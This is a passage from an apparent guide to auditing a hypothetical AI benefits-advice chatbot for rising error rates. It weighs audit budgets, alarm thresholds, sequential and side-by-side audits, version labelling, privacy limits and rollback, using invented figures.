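- An expert review costs £10, or a quarter of an hour of an adviser's time.
- A severe error costs £600 on average, because many users find out in time. Any other wrong answer costs £5. The average wrong answer therefore costs about £20.
- A false alarm costs £4,000 in staff time.
- The error rate rises once a year and stays high until someone fixes the cause.

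These figures are invented, and real ones vary widely. For example, *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) prices a human review at $0.20, twenty times its price for a call to an LLM judge, but $0.20 would not pay for a benefits adviser to check an answer.

A rise in the error rate from 4% to 5% does about £10,000 of harm a week. A rise to 4.5% does half as much, but confirming it with a random audit would take about 9,900 reviews, nearly the whole year's budget. One percentage point is therefore a sensible minimum rise to detect. The operator might accept two false alarms a year and a four-week delay in detection, during which users would receive 2,000 extra wrong answers.

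### What a late alarm costs

At 200 random audits a week, the 6,600 extra wrong answers that users receive before the operator detects a rise to 5% cost them £132,000. More audits would shorten the delay, but the operator has to pay for them all year. If it reviews n answers a week, the yearly cost in pounds is

10 × 52 × n + 20 × 500 × 2,640 / n

The first term is the cost of the audits. The second is the harm from 500 extra wrong answers a week over the 2,640 / n weeks it takes to detect the increase.

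| Audits a week | Yearly cost of audits | Weeks to detect the rise | Extra wrong answers | Cost of those answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | £52,000 | 26.4 | 13,200 | £264,000 | £316,000 |
| 200 | £104,000 | 13.2 | 6,600 | £132,000 | £236,000 |
| 300 | £156,000 | 8.8 | 4,400 | £88,000 | £244,000 |
| 400 | £208,000 | 6.6 | 3,300 | £66,000 | £274,000 |

The total cost is lowest at about 225 audits a week, where the two terms are equal. Going from 200 to 300 audits a week costs another £52,000 a year and prevents 2,200 wrong answers, so the extra audits save money only if the average wrong answer costs more than about £24. If there are two such rises in the error rate a year, this threshold falls to about £12. The best number of audits grows with the square root of the cost of a wrong answer, so an operator whose errors are four times as costly needs twice as many audits.

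The calculation assumes that nothing else would reveal the rise in the error rate. If complaints would reveal it within three weeks anyway, extra audits are worth much less. Extra audits also don't shorten the repair, and each week of repair adds another 500 wrong answers.

#### The price of a false alarm

An operator for whom a false alarm is as bad as 200 wrong answers should accept a fairly sensitive alarm, because a rise in the error rate to 5% would cause more wrong answers than that in three days.

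Factories have long set alarm limits this way. *Economic Design of Fraction Defective Control Charts* (1975) searches for the sample size, alarm limit and sampling interval that minimise the total cost of sampling, investigating alarms and making defective products. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use a more detailed formula by Lorenzen and Vance, which also covers the time needed to find and remove a fault. They report a design that costs about 43% less than one published in 2011. However, *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (2017) disputes that formula for charts such as the CUSUM, which carry evidence over from one sample to the next.

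A simpler calculation is enough for the hypothetical service. The table applies the CUSUM thresholds calculated earlier to 200 audits a week, assuming the error rate rises to 8% once a year.

| Threshold | False alarms a year | Extra wrong answers before detection | Yearly cost if a false alarm costs £4,000 | Yearly cost if it costs £20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.5 | 1,400 | £54,000 | £158,000 |
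| 4 | 2.2 | 2,000 | £49,000 | £83,000 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 2,600 | £55,000 | £67,000 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 3,200 | £65,000 | £69,000 |

If a false alarm costs £4,000, a threshold of 4 is cheapest. If it costs £20,000, a threshold of 5 is cheapest, but 6 costs only about £2,000 more and makes false alarms nearly three times rarer. Costs change little near the best threshold, so rough estimates are usually enough to choose one.

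### Acceptance sampling

Manufacturers have a similar problem when they buy parts in batches and can test only a few from each. In the simplest scheme in NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, the buyer inspects n items and rejects the batch if more than c are defective. The parties choose a good quality level, at which the buyer should usually accept the batch, and a bad one, at which the buyer should usually reject it. The earlier audit is a plan of this kind, with n = 211 answers, c = 13 (an alarm at fourteen errors), a good level of 4% and a bad level of 8%.

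Rejecting a week's answers from an advisory service protects only later users, because the people who asked already have their answers by the time an expert reads any of them. A factory, by contrast, can hold a rejected batch and inspect every item.

#### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Acceptance sampling offers a way to make large audits cheaper. In a sequential plan, the inspector decides after each item whether to accept the batch, reject it or continue. To distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 4%, the operator can score each answer as in a CUSUM, but without resetting the total:

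wrong answer: ln(0.05 / 0.04) = +0.223

right answer: ln(0.95 / 0.96) = −0.0105

In a sequential audit, the operator concludes that the error rate has risen if the total log-likelihood ratio reaches ln(0.80 / 0.05), or 2.77, and that it has not if the total falls to ln(0.20 / 0.95), or −1.56. These limits give a false-alarm rate of about 5% and a power of about 80%, like the fixed sample of 2,640 reviews. But the sequential audit takes on average about 1,190 reviews if the error rate is still 4% and 1,580 if it has risen to 5%. This design suits the enlarged audits that a jump in user reports triggers, since about half of them would find no rise. However, the operator doesn't know in advance how many reviewers it will need.

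#### Switching between normal and tighter inspection

Industrial standards also vary the amount of inspection with recent results. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* traces the best-known rules to American military tables from the Second World War, which became an international standard in 1974. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* sets out the current version. Inspectors tighten inspection after rejecting two out of five or fewer consecutive batches, and return to normal after accepting five in a row. If they reject five batches under tighter inspection, they stop using samples to accept the product.

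Suppose the invented service treats each week as a batch, rejects the batch if 200 reviews find at least fourteen errors, and raises an alarm after two rejections within five weeks. At an error rate of 4%, this would happen only about once in five years. If the rate rises to 6%, the chance of an alarm in the first five weeks is 51%, but if it rises to 5%, the chance is only 13%. The rule therefore prevents a single unlucky week from raising an alarm, but it is poor at detecting a one-point rise.

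Manufacturers with good results can qualify for lighter inspection, including permission to skip some batches. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) is meant for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one process. A new model or prompt changes an advisory service's process, so a good record with the old version does not justify fewer audits of the new one.

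### Five designs on the same budget

The table compares five ways to spend 10,400 reviews a year:

- **All random:** 200 random answers a week.
- **Random core plus reported answers:** 150 unreported and 50 reported answers a week, weighted to estimate the overall error rate.
- **High-harm topics:** 100 answers a week from these topics and 100 from the rest.
- **Growing audit:** 140 random answers a week, with 3,120 reviews in reserve for sequential audits when reports jump.
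- **Side-by-side audits:** a comparison of the old and new versions at each release, with no weekly audit.

Times are those needed for an 80% chance of detection, except that those for the growing audit are averages.

| Design | Error rate rises to 5% on all subjects | Outdated page raises housing errors to 14% | Severe errors double |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 13 weeks | 4 weeks | 45 weeks |
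| Random core plus reported answers | 15 weeks | 5 weeks | 51 weeks |
| High-harm topics | 22 weeks | 7 weeks | 11 weeks |
| Growing audit | 2.7 weeks | 2 weeks | 65 weeks |
| Side-by-side audits | Before release, if an update is the cause | Not detected | Rarely detected |

The growing audit detects ordinary faults much faster than the other designs because it reserves reviews for the weeks when something may be wrong. If nobody reports the new errors, however, its 140 routine reviews take 19 weeks to detect a rise to 5%, compared with 13 weeks for the all-random design.

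In *MLDEMON*, Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022) tested a similar combination on eight data streams, including spam emails and photographs of masked faces. Their policy requests more expert labels when the incoming data look unusual, but always requests some. Overall, it balanced the number of labels against monitoring accuracy better than two simpler policies, one that requested labels on a fixed schedule and one that requested them only after a warning. The warning-based policy usually worked better than the schedule but sometimes much worse, because a model's accuracy can fall without any visible change in its inputs. The warnings came from the data rather than from user reports. The theoretical guarantee for *MLDEMON* also assumes gradual change, whereas a software release can raise the error rate overnight.

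Oversampling high-harm topics cuts the time to detect a doubling of severe errors from 45 weeks to 11, assuming the doubling affects high-harm topics as much as others. But it makes the overall estimate less precise, since 200 reviews divided this way give only as much precision as about 122 random ones.

#### Why diagnosis needs more reported answers

Under Neyman allocation, the best estimate of the overall error rate uses only about five reported answers a week. But the operator needs examples of a fault to diagnose it, and reported answers contain fifteen times as many errors as a random sample of the same size.

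Suppose a fault raises the error rate from 4% to 5%, so that it causes one in five of the wrong answers, and an engineer needs three examples to recognise the pattern. If experts audit five reported and 195 unreported answers, they find about twelve errors, and there is a 44% chance that at least three come from the fault. If they audit 50 reported and 150 unreported answers instead, they find about 39 errors, and the chance rises to 99%. The calculation holds only if users report errors caused by the fault about as readily as other errors.

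The difference is even larger for severe errors. A random audit of 80 answers a week would find about four a year. Users send about 50 reports a week on high-harm topics, and six of those concern severe errors if users report them at the usual rate. Reviewing 15 of the 50 would find nearly two severe errors a week.

### Side-by-side audits at each release

An operator can test an update before any user sees it. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a staged release that starts with a fixed set of test prompts. Next, in shadow traffic, the operator copies live questions to the new version and records its answers without showing them to users. Then, in a canary release, the new version serves a small share of users.

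Shadow traffic supplies two answers to every question, one from each version of the system. Experts can skip the pairs that match, since both answers are then right or both wrong. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) uses the disagreement rate as an upper limit on the rise in the error rate. If the versions disagree on 0.8% of questions, the error rate cannot have risen by more than 0.8 points, so an audit that tolerates a one-point rise needs no expert review. If the disagreement rate exceeds the tolerance, experts review a sample of the disagreements.

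In tests at a one-point tolerance, 56% of the updates that were safe to release needed no labels. Those with too many disagreements to pass without labels needed a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when labelling random inputs. The method caught nearly 99% of deliberately damaged updates that raised the error rate by at least two points. However, the tests used classification tasks, in which a program can easily check whether two answers match. Balachandran's guarantee does not cover open-ended text that a judge has to assess.

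Because two versions of a benefits chatbot will almost never word an answer identically, the operator could have a program extract the key facts from each answer, such as whether the claimant qualifies, the amount and the deadline, and compare those. Suppose an update changes 2% of answers from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right. Detecting this one-point rise in the error rate takes about 1,855 questions, by the formula for paired comparisons. If the program finds a difference on a tenth of them, the experts have to review about 370 answers, two per question, instead of 3,710. They should also read some of the pairs that the program marks as matching, because it may overlook a missing exception.

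Side-by-side audits catch a bad update before it harms anyone. They can't detect an outdated page that both versions use, a change in users' questions after the release, or a server fault that appears a month later.

### Which answers can go out unreviewed

For the most harmful errors, an operator may prefer to have an expert check the answer before the user receives it. If a review is perfect, it pays when

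chance of an error × cost of the error > cost of the review

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) uses this rule to decide which answers to accept, and shows how fragile the rule can be. A recalibration lowered one model's highest confidence score on a set of maths questions from 0.900015 to 0.899516. Because the limit was 0.9, the share of answers accepted without review fell from 73% to zero.

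On high-harm topics, the invented service's average answer causes about £5 of harm, so reviewing every answer at £10 each would cost more than the harm it prevented. But suppose the LLM judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity screens the week's 5,000 answers on these topics. It flags 400, of which 32 contain severe errors, and the expected harm per flagged answer is about £50. Reviewing the flagged answers would cost £4,000 a week and prevent up to £19,800 of harm. This cost is twice the audit budget, and users would have to wait for the flagged answers, but these reviews may be a better use of new money than more random audits.

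*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that reviewers should weigh an error's likelihood, its impact, the cost of checking for it and whether a review can correct it. On its benchmark, when reviewers could check 20% of answers, ranking answers by all these factors left users exposed to almost the same share of wrong answers as ranking them by risk alone. *The Checking Problem* (2026) adds that full review makes sense when checking an answer is much cheaper than producing it. Benefits advice often doesn't meet that condition, because an adviser may have to work out the claimant's entitlement from scratch to check it.

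#### Approving a release rule with expert evaluations

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) shows how expert evaluations can establish which answers are safe to release. In the systems studied, one model writes an answer, another scores it, and the first may revise the answer several times. The operator considers several release rules, each with a minimum score and a maximum number of attempts. Experts grade a sample of the answers that each rule would release. The operator approves a rule only if its sample contains fewer errors than would be plausible at the highest acceptable error rate, using a binomial test corrected for testing many rules. The operator then picks the approved rule that releases the most answers and sends the rest to people.

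Cho and Sun tried this on 8,495 questions about financial reports, with a maximum error rate of 5% and a 10% chance of approving an unsafe rule. With 1,000 evaluations, the system released an average of 2.5% of answers, because 27 of the 30 trials ended without an approved rule. With 5,000 evaluations, it released 24%, and about 1.2% of those were wrong. When the system instead released every answer that the second model repeatedly scored highly, it released 77% to 87% of answers, but with error rates of 5.7% to 8.2%.

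The method needs many evaluations partly because it spreads them over rules it will reject. In this experiment, at most about one in eight evaluations were of the rule it usually chose. The number of evaluations needed also grows with the inverse square of the gap between a rule's error rate and the limit. Cho and Sun's simulations needed 600 evaluations for a gap of five points and 16,300 for a gap of one point.

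For the invented service, showing that an error rate of 4% is below a 5% limit would take about 2,740 evaluations for a single rule, or nearly fourteen weeks of audits. Cho and Sun's labels came mostly from a benchmark's answer key, which they checked and corrected, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when experts miss errors. The approval also assumes that the models stay the same, so an operator would still need to monitor released answers for a later rise in the error rate.

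### Linking reports to versions

User reports are much more useful if the operator knows which version produced each answer. Suppose a canary release sends a fifth of the service's questions to a new version with an error rate of 6%. In a week, the new version draws about 129 reports on 10,000 answers, while the old one draws 400 on 40,000. The difference is 2.6 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a problem. Without version labels, the operator would see 529 reports instead of 500, an increase of little more than one standard deviation. The canary also results in 200 extra wrong answers a week, compared with 1,000 under a full release.

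Both groups see the same news and have the same holidays, so comparing them removes many of the influences that make weekly counts hard to interpret. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes similar checks that compare a test group with a control group, and notes that Google has a similar system. The comparison can still mislead if the new version changes how people respond to errors, for instance by sounding more confident, so the operator should also audit some answers from both groups.

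The version label has to cover more than the model. As InfoQ (2026) points out, Claude Code's decline in spring 2026 came from changes to the product around the model. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every log entry record the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy, along with an anonymised session number. A service that looks up documents should also record which edition of each page it used, so that the operator can find every answer that relied on a faulty page.

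Labels help only if someone compares them with user reports. According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's 2025 postmortem, the company had no clear way to connect online complaints with its recent infrastructure changes.

### Privacy limits on audits

To audit randomly chosen answers, experts have to read conversations in which people discuss their income, health and family. The operator should remove names and account numbers, restrict access and keep a record of who reads what. It also has to leave in the facts that determine whether the answer is right, such as the person's rent when the advice is about housing benefit.

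If staff may read only reported conversations, they cannot run a random audit. Letting users opt out of review leaves a smaller gap in the audit's coverage. If 5% of answers are off limits and the error rate among the rest is 4%, the overall rate could be from 3.8% to 8.8%. The true figure is probably near 4%, but the operator cannot confirm that from the audit. The operator should at least track the opt-out rate, since a change in who opts out can look like a change in the error rate.

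### What to do after an alarm

The operator first checks that the alarm is not the result of stricter reviewers or a different mix of questions. It can then limit the harm before it is certain of the cause. A sequential audit takes about a week and a half to confirm a rise to 5%, during which the extra errors cost users about £16,000. If restoring the previous version costs £4,000, the operator should do so immediately when the probability that the update is to blame exceeds 25%. With one real rise in errors and about one random jump in reports a year, about half the alarms from the report count are real. If the jump closely follows a release and mostly involves the new version, the operator should usually restore the old one at once.

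A rollback has to restore everything that changed, because an old model may work badly with a new search index. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) treats the whole configuration as the unit of rollback, including the search indexes and data processing that a model depends on.

Rolling back won't fix errors caused by an outdated page. The operator can instead stop the chatbot from answering questions on the page's subject and direct users to an adviser until someone corrects the page. *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for clinical AI, automates a similar step with a "circuit breaker" that reduces the system's autonomy when monitoring results get worse.

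Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) compared ways of responding when a predictive model's performance declines in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*. Their policy retrains a model only if a detector has raised an alarm, enough correct labels have arrived and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Otherwise it alerts staff and keeps the current model running. A retrained model first serves a fifth of the traffic, then all of it while the old one runs in the background. The policy restores the old model if the new one does worse or the incoming data are corrupt. After a rollback due to corrupt data, it blocks retraining until the data are clean or a time limit expires.

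This caution did not always help. When the retraining cost was low, the policies that often retrained did best. Within a limited range of higher retraining costs, the cautious policy beat three simpler ones on four of the 13 data streams. When retraining cost no more than a single wrong prediction, removing the trial stages improved the results on 11 of the 13 streams, because good updates reached users sooner. An update to a benefits service costs far more than one wrong answer, so a trial stage is easier to justify there, but the operator should keep it short.

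Once the harm is contained, the experts read more reported answers to find the cause. After the repair, the operator reruns the failed questions, then uses its logs to find and warn users who received the wrong advice. The warning may still arrive in time, because a claimant may not act on an answer for weeks. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals hold a blameless review after each AI error or near miss. The review records the input, the output, the answer the system should have given and how someone noticed the problem. It ends with a corrective action, a person responsible for it, a timetable and a follow-up plan.

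### The complete plan

No single design meets all the operator's targets, so the plan combines several. Its main weakness is in detecting a rise in plausible errors that users do not report. Unless a side-by-side audit catches such a rise before release, the plan's 80 random reviews a week would take 33 weeks to detect an increase to 5%. Spending the whole budget on random reviews would shorten this to 13 weeks. In quiet periods, the operator can reduce the delay by spending unused reserve on more random reviews. The reserve covers an average year with one real rise. A second rise would require extra money or a pause in routine audits.

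| Decision | Choice for the invented service |
|---|---|
| Error | An answer that would lead a claimant to the wrong benefit, amount or deadline, or omits an exception that applies |
| Severe error | A wrong answer that could cost the claimant thousands of pounds |
| Smallest rise worth catching | From 4% to 5%, or 500 extra wrong answers a week |
| Tolerable delay | Four weeks |
| Tolerable false alarms | Two a year |
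| Random audit | 80 answers a week (4,160 reviews a year), marked without sight of user reports |
| Reported answers | 30 a week (1,560 a year), half of them on high-harm topics, for diagnosis only |
| Planted cases | 5 a week (260 a year), to check the reviewers |
| Side-by-side audits | Four releases a year, with about 370 reviews each (1,480 a year) |
| Reserve | 2,940 reviews a year for enlarged audits, with enough reviewers on call for 1,000 a week |
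| First alarm rule | More than 545 reports in a week starts a sequential audit of random answers; the operator adjusts this limit if reporting habits change |
| Second alarm rule | A CUSUM on the random audit, with a threshold of 4 |
| Severe errors | Every confirmed case leads to a correction and a search for similar answers |
| Expected delay | 2.7 weeks for a rise to 5% that users report at the usual rate; 2.5 weeks for a rise to 8% that they do not report |
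| Expected false alarms | About one a year |
| Immediate response | Restore the previous configuration if a recent release is the likely cause; otherwise send affected subjects to an adviser |
| Follow-up | Find the cause, repair it, retest the failed questions, warn affected users and hold a blameless review |
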